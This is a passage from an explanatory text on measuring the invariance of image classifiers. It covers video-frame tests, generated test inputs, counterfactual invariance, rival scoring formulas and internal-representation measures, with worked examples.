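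A successful proof covers infinitely many angles, which no search can do, but it applies only to one photograph and to rotation as the software performs it. It also doesn't show that the range was well chosen. Tramèr and colleagues examined a digit classifier that had been validly proven to give the same answer for every image in a set, even though the set included pictures of other digits.

### Neighbouring video frames

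Video is a source of similar images that no software has altered, because two frames a fraction of a second apart usually show the same object in nearly the same position. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) built one set per video from a randomly chosen frame and up to ten frames on either side of it, or about 0.3 seconds each way.

Closeness in time was an unreliable sign of similarity. Four expert annotators reviewed 71,660 pairs of frames and accepted 81% of them. They rejected pairs for significant motion, a significant change in background or blur, or a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, that was visible in only one frame. They saw one pair at a time because people who watch a whole sequence can miss large changes. They then reviewed the rejected and doubtful pairs together and kept a frame only if a strict majority found it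 similar. This left 3,139 sets.

Shankar and colleagues scored each network on the worst accepted frame in each set. In one of their two collections, a ResNet152 adapted to video frames was right on 84.8% of the central frames and 70.2% of the worst neighbours, a drop of 14.6 points. Without the human review, which removed pairs that differed too much, the drop would have been 16.2 points, so most of it remains after the review.

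Training a network on pictures with added noise, blur or JPEG compression did not make it noticeably steadier across frames. One such network dropped 15.6 points, compared with 15.0 for the same design without this training. A network can evidently learn to handle an artificial family of transformations and still be sensitive to small natural changes.

However, neighbouring frames don't isolate a single aspect, because the object may turn slightly, move closer and catch the light differently all at once. A changed label therefore can't be attributed to rotation. The sets also contain only changes that happen within a third of a second, so they never include the same ship in both summer and winter.

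### Pictures from generative models

Larger changes can be produced with a generative model, which turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. Altering the numbers can change things that are hard to write as operations, such as the style of a handwritten digit. Testers typically start from a picture that the classifier labels correctly and alter the latent vector until the classifier changes its label. They count this as a failure of the classifier, assuming that the new picture still deserves the old label.

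Riccio and Tonella checked that assumption for five test generators. Two use generative models, and the other three alter pixels directly or redraw a digit's outline. Each generator produced 100 pictures from MNIST and 100 from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Four of them also produced 20 pictures each from ImageNet. The classifier got all of these pictures wrong. Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people online and had two judge each picture. A picture was valid if a person could assign it a label from the task, such as a digit from 0 to 9.

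After Riccio and Tonella excluded the pictures on which the two judges disagreed, people found an average of 96% of the MNIST pictures and 81% of the SVHN pictures valid. But valid pictures didn't always keep their label, and on SVHN an average of only 38% of them still showed the original digit.

The loss was large for Sinvad, one of the generators. Of its 100 SVHN pictures, the judges agreed on 74 and found 67 valid, but only 9% of the valid ones had kept their label. So only about six of the 100 apparent classifier mistakes were confirmed. Most of the rest were convincing house numbers that had become a different digit, and the classifier may well have read them correctly.

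These rates don't apply to generated pictures in general, because the generators searched for pictures of a 5 that the classifier wouldn't label "5". An easy way to avoid that label is to produce a picture that isn't a 5.

Newer generators have the same problem, though its extent depends heavily on the subject of the picture. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared three types of generative model using 364 human judges, again with two per picture. The table shows the results for diffusion models, which build a picture by gradually removing noise, at the larger of two step sizes.

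| Pictures | Mislabelled by the classifier | Valid according to both judges | Valid and kept the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| SVHN | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| CIFAR10 | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 73 | 73 | 63 |

Across all models and settings, between 23% and 100% of the pictures were valid, and between 18% and 100% of the valid ones kept their label. Maryam and colleagues included disputed pictures in the total when they calculated validity, whereas Riccio and Tonella removed them, so the two sets of validity rates aren't directly comparable.

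A tester can get more usable pictures by staying close to typical ones. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, pulled each latent vector w towards the average vector w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

At ψ = 1 nothing changes, and smaller values give more typical pictures. On MNIST, people accepted 11 of 25 pictures at ψ = 1 and 20 of 25 at ψ = 0.6. Over the same change, a measure of how much the accepted pictures differed fell from 0.194 to 0.152. Across all settings, people accepted 44% to 80% of the pictures from MNIST, 52% to 68% from CIFAR10, and 88% to 100% from Fashion MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes. These percentages are rough because each setting had about 25 pictures.

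Software can only partly replace the human judges. Riccio and Tonella tried two automatic checkers, each using a network that learns to compress and rebuild the training pictures. If the network rebuilds a picture badly, the picture counts as invalid. The checkers agreed with people 78% of the time, but they measure only whether a picture resembles the training data, so they can't detect whether a 5 has become a 6. When one generator turned house numbers into plain black-and-white digits, the checkers rejected at least 99% of them, while people found 61% valid.

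Researchers don't fully agree on what to ask human judges. Riccio and Tonella count an obviously doctored picture of a dog as valid as long as people can see that it is a dog. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, say that a cartoon-like picture is arguably not a valid test even if people can recognise the object. They ask people to rate realism separately, on a scale from 0 to 1, and report how often people were unsure about the label.

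A realistic generated picture with the right label may still be unsuitable for testing invariance. If a generator changes a ship's heading, colour and background all at once, the result can still be a ship, but it doesn't belong in the set of similar inputs for any one of those changes. Programs that write paraphrases for testing language models have the same problem.

### When the partner input never existed

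Suppose a network predicts a product's star rating from the text of a review, and a tester wants to know whether the prediction depends on who wrote the review. The set of inputs similar to Ann's review of some shoes would include the review Ben would have written if he had bought the same shoes and liked them equally well. Ben never bought them, so no video or archive contains his review, and swapping a few words in Ann's wouldn't produce it.

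Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define invariance for such cases. Let Z be the aspect that shouldn't matter, here the author, and let X(z) be the text that would have existed if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. They call a predictor f counterfactually invariant when changing Z alone never changes its prediction:

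f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′,

apart from exceptions that have zero probability. Nobody can check this directly, because at most one of the two texts exists. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive a condition that every counterfactually invariant predictor must meet and that ordinary data can test. Their own examples concern the tone of product reviews and the genre of films, but the reasoning also applies to authors.

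The condition depends on how the data arose. With star ratings, the reviewer's opinion comes first and shapes the text. In that case the condition is

f(X) ⊥ Z | Y,

which means that among reviews with the same true rating Y, the predictions have the same distribution for every author. Suppose Ann and Ben have each written 200 four-star reviews, and the network predicts five stars for 30% of hers and 10% of his. The gap is too large to be chance, so the network fails the condition.

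If the network instead predicts how many readers will find a review helpful, the text causes the votes. The condition is then usually f(X) ⊥ Z, which means the predictions must have the same distribution for both authors overall, without first grouping the reviews by their votes. The exception is when the data were selected in a way that links the author to the votes. The two conditions are generally incompatible, and a tester has to know something about the source of the data to choose between them.

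An invariant predictor can only use the parts of the text that the author doesn't affect. Veitch and colleagues assume that these parts are statistically unrelated to the author (in the star-rating case, among reviews with the same rating), so an invariant predictor must meet the condition. The assumption can be wrong. If Ann mostly reviews shoes and Ben mostly reviews books, the topic is linked to the author, even though switching the author of a given review wouldn't change its topic. A network that responds to the topic could then fail the condition despite being invariant.

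Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the condition compares whole groups of reviews. Suppose half of each author's four-star reviews are about shoes and half are about books. The network predicts five stars for Ann's shoe reviews and three for her book reviews, and does the opposite for Ben. Both authors get the same mixture of predictions, so the network passes. But each prediction would have been different if the other author had written the review. The test can also miss a dependence on authors who aren't in the data, or a dependence hidden by an unrecorded common cause of the author and the text.

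Veitch and colleagues tested how much this gap matters by adding an artificial aspect to clothing reviews, so that they could construct each review's partner. They marked the reviews at random, for instance by changing "the" to "thexxxxx", with the marks correlated with the rating. Reversing the marks gave each review's exact partner. They then trained versions of BERT, a language model, with a penalty for violating one of the two conditions. With the condition that suits star ratings, the share of predictions that changed when the marks were reversed fell to as little as 1.4%. With the other condition, the share was 2.8% at best, and accuracy fell.

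For real reviews, the partners had to be approximated by exchanging positive and negative adjectives. A penalty for the right condition again made the predictions steadier, while a penalty for the wrong condition made a product-category classifier more sensitive to the exchange. These partners are crude, since an unhappy customer would write a different review, not the same one with "great" changed to "terrible".

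## Why does partial invariance have no single correct score?

The missing formula is a problem even when the similar sets are exact and few enough to list. Take the 16 black-and-white images of 2 by 2 pixels. Under quarter turns, they form six orbits:

- the all-white image, on its own
- the all-black image, on its own
- the four images with one black pixel
- the four images with three black pixels
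- the four images with two black pixels side by side
- the two images with two black pixels on a diagonal

Suppose a classifier gives a single label to each of the first five orbits but gives the two diagonal images different labels. It is consistent on 5 of the 6 orbits. Those five orbits contain 14 of the 16 images. A tester could also count in other ways:

| What the tester counts | Score |
|---|---|
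| Orbits with a single label | 5/6 = 83.3% |
| Images in those orbits | 14/16 = 87.5% |
| Orbits with a single label, ignoring one-image orbits | 3/4 = 75.0% |
| Each image against its 90°, 180° and 270° rotations | 44/48 = 91.7% |
| Pairs of different images in the same orbit | 18/19 = 94.7% |

Each count is reasonable. For example, we might ignore the two one-image orbits because no classifier can fail on them, or count pairs because invariance is defined in terms of pairs.

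All five scores reach 100% for exactly the same classifiers, the ones that give each orbit a single label. Perfect invariance is therefore well defined, but partial invariance has no single scale. Income inequality is similar. It is zero when everyone earns the same, but economists have several indices for measuring it otherwise, which sometimes rank two countries in opposite orders.

### Five choices

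Anyone who writes a score for partial invariance has to decide:

1. what to compare
2. how to measure the distance between two outputs
3. how to combine the results for many inputs and operations
4. how much weight each input and operation gets
5. what to divide the result by

Most classifiers assign a probability to every label and output the most probable one, so a tester can compare either the labels or the probabilities. Suppose one network gives "ship" 51% for the upright photograph and 49% for the rotated one, with the rest going to "barge". Its label changes, although its probabilities hardly move. In a second network, the probability of "ship" drops from 99% to 55%, but the label stays the same. The second network is more invariant if the tester compares labels, but the first is more invariant if the tester compares probabilities.

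The tester also has to choose what to compare each prediction with. *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness* (Ng, Cho and colleagues, 2022) uses the most common label among the altered versions of an input, instead of the label of the original. Suppose a network labels the original photograph "barge" and all five rotated versions "ship". Its score is 0% if the rotated versions are compared with the original, 100% if they are compared with the most common label, and 67% if all six pictures are compared with each other, because 10 of the 15 pairs agree.

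For probabilities, there are many distances to choose from. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, studied networks that classify three-dimensional shapes, and used

(1/NK) Σi Σj KL(M(xi) ‖ M(gj xi)),

an average over N shapes and K transformations g. M(x) is the list of probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one list of probabilities stands in for another. It depends on the order of the lists. From 90/10 to 50/50 it is 0.37, but from 50/50 to 90/10 it is 0.51. It also has no upper limit, so nobody can read it as a percentage.

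Measuring the distance between internal representations requires further choices, including which distance to use. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) compared three distances and found that they ranked 27 representations similarly, but agreed much less when the control cases were excluded.

The choice of divisor can matter as much as the distance. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, tested a network that predicts the energy, forces and stress in a collection of atoms. For a quantity that rotation shouldn't change, their error is the standard deviation of the network's outputs over all rotations of the input:

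A(f, x) = √(average over g of ‖f(gx) − f̄‖²),

where f̄ is the average output. For most quantities the error fell during training, but for stress it rose from its starting value. The untrained network's stress predictions were all close to zero, and numbers close to zero can't differ much. Dividing by the typical size of the output would correct for this.

Another kind of score divides the size of the inconsistency by the network's total error. In the trained network, Domina and colleagues found a median ratio of 10% for energy, 31% for forces and 26% for stress.

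The divisor can also be a number of inputs. Testers of language models, for example, sometimes count only the questions that a model answered correctly in their original wording. Suppose network A is right on 80 of 100 original inputs and stays right under every change on 60 of them, while network B is right on 60 and stays right on 50. Network A scores higher if the tester divides by all 100 inputs (60% against 50%), but network B scores higher if the tester divides by the number of original inputs each network got right (83% against 75%).

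### Averages and worst cases

Three scores for labels are in common use. Take inputs x1 to xm and operations t1 to tn, leaving out the operation that does nothing. Let f be 1 if two labels match and 0 if they don't, and let yi be the correct label for xi. Then:

Agreement rate = (1/mn) Σi Σj f(M(xi), M(tj(xi)))

All-or-nothing agreement = (1/m) Σi Πj f(M(xi), M(tj(xi)))

Robust accuracy = (1/m) Σi f(M(xi), yi) Πj f(M(tj(xi)), yi)

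The agreement rate is the share of all transformed inputs that keep the original's label. The second formula gives the share of inputs whose label never changes, because Π multiplies the results for each input and a single mismatch makes the product 0. Liao and colleagues use this second score as their baseline and point out that a mean could replace the product.

Robust accuracy also requires the label to be correct every time, so it can never be higher than all-or-nothing agreement or ordinary accuracy. On a test with ten equally common classes, a classifier that always outputs "ship" gets 100% on the first two scores and 10% on robust accuracy. Including correctness makes robust accuracy more useful to many buyers, but it doesn't measure invariance alone, since a network with a low score may be inconsistent or consistently wrong.

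All-or-nothing agreement also depends on how many operations the tester tries. Suppose a network has a 2% chance of changing its label at each angle, independently of the other angles. Its agreement rate is 98% however many angles there are, but its all-or-nothing agreement is about 90% with 5 angles and 55% with 30. Real failures aren't independent, so the drop is usually smaller, but adding an angle can never raise the score. Published figures are therefore comparable only if the testers used the same operations.

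The choice between an average and a product can also reverse a ranking. The table shows how often each of two models gives a rotated image the same label as the original, for four images with five rotations each.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Agreement rate | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0% |
| Model B | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 70% | 50% |

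Model A is more invariant on the first score and Model B on the second. A compromise between the scores doesn't settle the ranking, because the ranking depends on which compromise someone chooses. If an image passes when at least four of its five rotations agree, Model A scores 100% and Model B 50%. If all five must agree, Model B scores higher.

Weights can reverse the ranking too. If pictures like images 1 and 2 make up more than two thirds of the inputs in practice, and pictures like images 3 and 4 make up the rest, Model B also has the higher agreement rate. Rotations can be weighted in the same way. If Model A's one mismatch per image is always at an angle that never occurs in practice, Model A is perfect for practical purposes. Liao's example is a model that works well up to 10° and fails beyond that. Its average over a wide range is poor, but it may suit someone whose pictures never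 tilt more than 10°.

Engstrom and colleagues saw such a reversal in real networks when they switched from random rotations and shifts to the worst-case ones. Networks with nearly the same robust accuracy can also fail in different patterns, so an equal score doesn't mean that two networks behave alike.

If one network keeps its label in every case where another does, and in some further cases too, it scores at least as high however the cases are weighted. Models A and B can't be ranked this way because each keeps its label in cases where the other doesn't. The same is almost always true of two networks of similar quality when they are tested on thousands of images at dozens of angles.

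### Adding confidence

Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, argue that a good score should also take account of confidence, meaning the probability a network gives to the label it outputs. Their score, effective invariance, is

EI = √(p · pt) if the two labels match, and 0 if they don't,

where p is the confidence for the original image and pt the confidence for the transformed one. A network that outputs "ship" with 90% and then 40% confidence gets √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. The score for a whole test set is the average over its images.

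They motivate the formula by comparing it with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between lists of probabilities that is 0 for identical lists. In one of their examples, a network gives the same label twice with high confidence, and the divergence is 0.076. In another, the confidence is low both times and the divergence is only 0.019, so by that measure the unsure network is more invariant. In a third, the label changes, but both lists are nearly flat and the divergence is only 0.029. Effective invariance gives the confident network the highest score and gives 0 to the example where the label changes.

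Deng and colleagues then computed the score for 150 networks that classify ImageNet photographs, 100 trained only on the ImageNet training set and 50 trained on additional images. They rotated the images by 90°, 180° and 270°, which doesn't require estimating pixel values, and in a separate test they removed the colour. They used the ordinary test set and seven others with different kinds of pictures, including sketches, blurred photographs, artworks, and photographs chosen because a ResNet50 misclassified them.

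The table shows the correlation between the 150 networks' invariance scores for rotation and their accuracy on each test set. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none. A good result for the divergence is close to −1, because low divergence means high invariance.

| Test set | Effective invariance | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 0.929 | −0.861 |
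| Artworks and other renditions | 0.928 | −0.173 |
| Sketches | 0.915 | 0.131 |
| Misclassified by ResNet50 | 0.910 | −0.297 |

They also tried five other scores, including the agreement rate and average confidence alone. All of them followed accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. On the other test sets, effective invariance followed accuracy better than the rest, with the agreement rate somewhat behind.

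This result helps someone choose an accurate network using only unlabelled pictures, because effective invariance doesn't require correct labels. It doesn't show that effective invariance is the ideal level, because accuracy is a different property, and a classifier can be perfectly invariant but inaccurate. If we judged invariance scores by how closely they follow accuracy, the best score would be accuracy itself.

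Effective invariance doesn't always give a perfectly invariant network the top score. A network that never changes its label and always has 60% confidence gets 0.60, while one that has 99% confidence but changes its label on a fifth of the rotated pictures gets 0.79. Doubling a network's final scores before they become probabilities raises its effective invariance without changing any labels. The penalty for low confidence is defensible, since a further small change might flip an uncertain label, but it means that effective invariance measures more than whether outputs stay the same.

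Confidence may also explain part of the correlation. In *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking*, Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) ranked 173 ImageNet networks and 89 vision-language models. On the artworks, the rank correlation between average confidence and accuracy was 0.829. Deng and colleagues had found 0.846 for effective invariance on the same pictures, with their own set of networks. Tu and colleagues got a correlation of 0.951 with a score that also reflects how well a network spreads its predictions over the labels. Neither of their scores measures invariance, because neither involves transforming the pictures.

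But confidence alone isn't a reliable substitute. On CIFAR10 pictures with heavy noise, the rank correlation between confidence and accuracy was only 0.051. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) explains that confidence can mislead when a network is confident about every picture but uses only a few of the labels.

In *Unsupervised Source-Free Ranking of Biomedical Segmentation Models Under Distribution Shift*, Talks, Marchesini and colleagues (2025) tested effective invariance on a new task, in which networks label every pixel of a medical or microscope image, for example as part of a cell nucleus or not. They added noise to the images and compared a version of effective invariance with a simpler score that only counts changed labels. The table shows each score's average rank correlation with the networks' actual performance.

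| Task | Networks | Effective invariance | Changed labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitochondria | 15 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Cell nuclei | 7 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Jaw scans | 8 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

Both scores work well here, but including confidence doesn't clearly help. Talks and colleagues think the difference on the jaw scans probably comes from confidence values that don't match how often the networks are right. There are too few networks for the smaller differences to mean much.

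Some poor networks got artificially high consistency by labelling every pixel the same. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was also much weaker in one test on networks that had been adapted to new images with a method that rewards consistent predictions. It was 0.91 on one collection of mitochondria images but only 0.24 on another, because a few networks consistently marked the wrong structures. The link between invariance and accuracy in ordinary networks can evidently break when training targets consistency directly. Deng and colleagues had similarly warned that networks with built-in rotation invariance may not follow their trend.

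### Equal weight for every rotation

For rotations, at least one of the five choices seems to have a natural answer, which is to give every rotation the same weight. Each of the four quarter turns gets a weight of 1/4. With all rotations of the circle, arcs of equal length get equal weight. Mathematicians call this weighting the normalised Haar measure, and *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) notes that it is widely used and often regarded as the uniform distribution over the group.

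Equal weighting is the only weighting that stays the same whichever picture in an orbit is taken as the starting point. This matters for overhead photographs, which have no upright position, so a score shouldn't depend on which way the camera was turned. The error used by Domina and colleagues has this property because it compares each output with the average over all rotations.

Even with equal weights, the score can depend on which picture the tester chooses as the original, if every other picture is compared with that one. Suppose a network labels the four quarter turns of a photograph "ship", "ship", "ship" and "barge". Two of the other three labels match if the original is labelled "ship", but none match if it is labelled "barge". Comparing all six pairs gives three matches regardless of which picture is the original.

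Equal weighting can settle how to weight the rotations of one picture, but not how to weight different pictures or how to combine the results. For 2 by 2 images, the scores 5/6 and 14/16 both treat the quarter turns equally, but they differ because the first counts orbits and the second counts images. Models A and B were also scored with equal weights for every rotation, and their ranking still depended on whether the tester averaged or multiplied the results.

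For many aspects, equal weighting isn't even possible. It works for finite groups and, more generally, for compact ones, which are roughly those whose operations don't go on without limit. A full turn returns a picture to its starting position, but a shape can be moved or enlarged forever. If every metre of an endless line gets the same positive weight, the total is infinite and no average exists. Domina and colleagues say that for non-compact groups, testers would have to restrict the range or choose weights to suit the task.

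Suppose a tester restricts resizing to between half and double the original size. Spreading the weight evenly over the scale factor, from 0.5 to 2, puts two thirds of it on enlargements. Spreading it evenly over ratios, so that halving and doubling count as equally large changes, puts half of it on enlargements. A network that fails on every enlargement and on no reduction scores 33% with the first method and 50% with the second. Weighting by ratio fits the mathematics of the group better, but nothing in that mathematics justifies stopping at double the size.

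An invariance score can depend heavily on where the tested range stops. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained several kinds of network on small movements of three-dimensional shapes and then tested them on larger ones. One kind, DeepSets, did little better than random guessing on movements outside its training range, so a tester could make its score look much better or worse by moving the limit.

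Rotations from -15° to 15° don't form a group, and changes of background have no natural group structure. Even where equal weighting exists, it may not suit the application. Most photographs of scenes are upright, so a score that weights upright and upside-down pictures equally is a poor guide to how a network will perform on holiday photos. *The geometry of invariant learning* makes the related point that poorly chosen weights can give a poor estimate of a network's error on real data.

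### Letting the use decide

One could instead start from what the network is for. If someone can say which situations will arise, how often, and what the network's mistakes will cost, they can calculate

Expected cost = Σ p(s) c(M, s).

Here s is a situation, such as one ship photographed at six angles, p(s) is how often it arises, and c(M, s) is the cost of the labels that M gives in it. Once p and c are fixed, the score has one correct value. That value may still be hard to measure, but only in the way that a population's average height is.

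Suppose a harbour office photographs each ship upright and at five other angles, and the two models behave as they do in the table above. If a clerk needs one minute to correct each label that differs from the upright photo's label, Model A's corrections take 1 minute per ship on average and Model B's take 1.5. If the clerk must also reopen a ship's record whenever any of its labels change, and this takes K minutes however many changed, the averages become 1 + K minutes for Model A and 1.5 + 0.5K for Model B. These are equal at K = 1, and Model B takes less time when K is larger. At K = 10, Model B takes 6.5 minutes per ship and Model A takes 11.

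A stated cost can also determine the distance between outputs. Suppose a network estimates a ship's length from photographs at four angles, and the cost of a mistake is the square of the error. *Exact Symmetry as Algebra* (2026) proves that the variance of the outputs over an orbit is a lower bound on the mean squared error over that orbit. For a quantity that rotation leaves unchanged, the relationship is

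mean squared error = variance of the outputs + (average output − true value)².

If the true length is 99 metres and the estimates are 98, 100, 102 and 100, the variance is 2 and the squared difference between the mean estimate and the true length is 1. These add up to a mean squared error of 3. The variance is the part caused by inconsistency among the estimates.

The right measure of inconsistency also depends on the loss. If the loss is the absolute error instead of the squared error, the corresponding lower bound is the average distance from the median, which is 1 metre for these estimates. Suppose a second network gives 98.8, 101.2, 98.8 and 101.2 metres. Its variance is lower, at 1.44, but its average distance from the median is higher, at 1.2 metres. The second network is therefore more consistent than the first under squared error but less consistent under absolute error.

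So a stated use can determine a score, but only for that use. Liao and colleagues wanted a network's rotation score to be the same whether the network detects vegetables or people, but a score based on costs can differ between those tasks. If two customers have different costs, one can be right to rank Model A first and the other to rank Model B first.

The harm a network does also tends to depend on whether its answer is wrong, rather than whether it changes. A network that estimates 101 metres at every angle is perfectly invariant, but its mean squared error is 4, so the inconsistent network, with an error of 3, is the better choice. In such cases the customer needs to know the network's error under realistic conditions, and a separate invariance score mainly helps explain where that error comes from. Less often, inconsistency is itself harmful, such as when a changed label creates work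 for a clerk or when two people with the same claim get different decisions.

Few people know their exact costs and frequencies, but they often don't need to. The harbour office can choose Model B without timing its clerks if it knows that reopening a record takes more than a minute.

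## How is invariance measured inside a network?

The harbour office only uses a network's labels, so it can judge the network by its labels. But someone who wants to reuse part of the network, or predict how it will handle unfamiliar pictures, also needs to know why the labels stay the same. If a classifier outputs "ship" at all four quarter turns of the ship photograph, there are at least three possible reasons:

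- The network computes the same representation at every angle.
- The representation changes with each turn, and a later layer cancels the change.
- The network hardly responds to any differences between pictures, including rotation.

The agreement rate and robust accuracy can't separate these cases, because they depend only on labels.

Kvinge and colleagues give a small example of a late correction. A function averages two numbers, x and y, so swapping them doesn't change the result. It first turns (x, y) into (2x, y), then turns any pair (a, b) into (a + 2b)/4. The first step turns (3, 5) into (6, 5) and (5, 3) into (10, 3), and the second step turns both results into 4.

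Late corrections matter because developers often keep the first layers of a trained network and train new final layers for another task. If the old final layers cancelled the effect of rotation, the new ones have to learn to cancel it too.

The distance between a network's representations of a picture and its rotated copy is a simple measure of invariance, but it depends on the scale of the representations. Kvinge and colleagues point out that one can multiply every number in a representation by c, and compensate in the next layer, without changing any output. With c = 1/10, the distance falls by 90%, so the same network looks ten times more invariant. Most internal measures therefore divide by a quantity that scales with the representation.

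### Counting how often a unit fires

Each number in a representation comes from one unit of the network. Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, treat each unit as a detector for some feature and test whether it still detects the feature after a transformation:

1. Choose a threshold for unit i that its value exceeds on 1% of random inputs. Above the threshold, the unit "fires".
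2. Find the set Z of inputs that activate the unit most strongly.
3. Transform each input z in Z, for example by rotations of less than 15°, to get a set T(z).
4. Calculate L(i), the share of these transformed inputs on which the unit fires.
5. Divide by G(i), the share of random inputs on which it fires.

In symbols,

S(i) = L(i) / G(i), with L(i) = (1/|Z|) Σz (1/|T(z)|) Σx fi(x),

where x runs over T(z), and fi(x) is 1 if the unit fires and 0 if it doesn't. Vertical bars give the number of members in a set. Some units signal their feature with a low value instead of a high one, so the test can also reverse the sign.

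A unit that fires on 60% of the transformed inputs scores 0.60/0.01 = 60, and the highest possible score is 100. The division prevents always-active units from scoring high, since a unit that fires on every transformed input and every random one scores only 1. A unit's scale doesn't affect its score, because halving its values also halves its threshold.

Goodfellow and colleagues score a whole network by averaging the scores of only the best units in its deepest layer, such as the top 20%. A useful network might have some units that represent what an object is and others that represent which way it faces. Averaging over all of them would lower the network's score for representing orientation.

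They tested units on computer-generated stripes and on natural video. For the video, T(z) contains the same patch of the picture up to five frames earlier or later. The table shows the scores of a convolutional deep belief network, an early kind of image network.

| Test | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted stripes | 68.7 | 95.3 |
| Rotated stripes | 52.3 | 77.8 |
| Video, sideways movement | 15.2 | 23.0 |
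| Video, rotation in depth | 10.7 | 19.3 |

The second layer is more invariant on every test. Part of the gain may come from patch size. A second-layer unit takes input from 31 by 31 pixels and a first-layer unit from 11 by 11, so the same shift is a smaller change for the second-layer unit. In stacked autoencoders, another early design, invariance rose much less with depth. Their deeper layers were more invariant to rotation but slightly less invariant to sideways movement.

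*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) objects that the measure assumes individual units specialise in particular invariances. This assumption can fail, as the averaging function shows. Its first step produces the numbers a and b, which both change under a swap. The combination a + 2b is invariant, but testing one unit at a time can't detect that.

Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, add that the 1% threshold has no justification and that testers have no rule for choosing what share of the units to keep. In their experiments, the measure often rated networks trained on transformed pictures as less invariant than networks trained without them. This comparison may be unfair to the original measure, because their version of the formula averages the local rate over all inputs rather than only those that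 strongly activate the unit. A unit can fire on 1% of ordinary pictures and 1% of rotated ones without firing on the same pictures, so this version is a weak measure of invariance.

### Comparing two kinds of variance

Quiroga and colleagues do without a threshold. For each unit they fill in a table with one row per picture and one column per transformation. The values here are invented:

| | 0° | 10° | 20° |
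|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Harbour | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Field | 10 | 11 | 12 |

Differences along a row come from rotation, while differences down a column come from the pictures. The measure is the ratio

NV = (average variance within rows) / (average variance within columns).

In the example, each row has a variance of 1 and each column a variance of 16, so the ratio is about 0.06. Doubling every number multiplies both variances by four and does not change the ratio. Without the division, comparing layers would mean little, because Quiroga and colleagues found that the variances were much larger in some layers than in others, and larger for CIFAR10 pictures than for handwritten digits.

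A ratio of 0 means exact invariance, and a ratio of 1 means that rotating a picture changes the unit's value as much as switching to another picture does. A dead unit, whose value never changes, gives 0/0, and Quiroga and colleagues set its ratio to 1 as a compromise. If a unit's value varies only under the transformations, the ratio is infinite. This can happen at the edges of images of centred digits, where every pixel is black unless the image is shifted.

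They chose not to rescale the ratio to run from 0 to 1, because "we lack a proper theory of approximate invariance" and such a scale would hide that. A ratio of 0.5 means only that the pictures cause twice as much variance as the transformations.

Quiroga and colleagues also tried analysis of variance, a standard statistical test of whether groups have different averages, with each transformation as a group. The test rejected invariance for almost every unit. Because it checks only whether invariance is perfect, it is as unhelpful for comparing networks as the all-or-nothing definition. Another version of the earlier variance ratio replaces the variances with average distances between values, which suits units whose values fall into separate clusters. With squared distances, it gives essentially the same result as the original ratio.

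To check the main measure, they trained networks on increasingly large ranges of rotations, shifts and size changes, and tested them all on the largest range. The ratio fell as the training range grew, mostly in the last few layers. This result is expected if the measure works, but it isn't conclusive, because training on rotated pictures guarantees at most steadier outputs.

The measure also changes little with sample size. Using 385 pictures and 385 transformations gave a value within 1.5% of the one from 2,304 of each. Thirty networks with different random starting weights had nearly the same ratio at each layer. However, the pattern across layers changed with the picture collection and the type of transformation, so a low ratio for rotated digits doesn't guarantee a low ratio for rotated photographs.

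### Distance from the centre of an orbit

A representation with 2,048 numbers is a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions, and an orbit of eight rotated pictures becomes eight points. Kvinge and colleagues measure how far these points lie from their centre, which takes all the units into account together. Their general formula, G-empirical equivariance deviation, is

E(f, G) = (1/|D||G|) Σx Σg m(f(gx), g f̂(x)).

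D is a set of pictures, G is a group of transformations and m is a distance. For invariance, each transformation g in G does nothing to the output, and f̂(x) is the average of f over the orbit of x, so no picture has to be treated as the original. Lower values of the measure mean more invariance.

For an internal representation f1, they divide by M, the average distance between the representations of different pictures:

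E_latent = (1/M) (1/|D||G|) Σx Σg m(f1(gx), f̂1(x)).

"Latent" refers to the space containing the representations. Dividing by M removes the effect of scale, but it also makes the score depend on where the representations of other digits lie. Suppose that in two networks the eight versions of a handwritten 4 lie equally far from their centre, but in the first they form a cluster well away from other digits, while in the second they are mixed in with other digits. Kvinge and colleagues argue that the first network is usually the more invariant one, and dividing by M gives it the better score.

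For the probabilities that come out of the network's last step, called the softmax, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence and divide by nothing further:

E_softmax = (1/|D||G|) Σx Σg KL(f(gx) ‖ f̂(x)).

They then trained ten ordinary convolutional networks and ten whose layers are designed to be equivariant to 45° turns. All of them trained on rotated digits and labelled more than 98% of the test digits correctly. Which design looked more invariant depended on the measure:

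| Measure | More invariant design |
|---|---|
| Softmax, Kullback–Leibler divergence | Equivariant |
| Latent, Euclidean distance divided by M | Equivariant |
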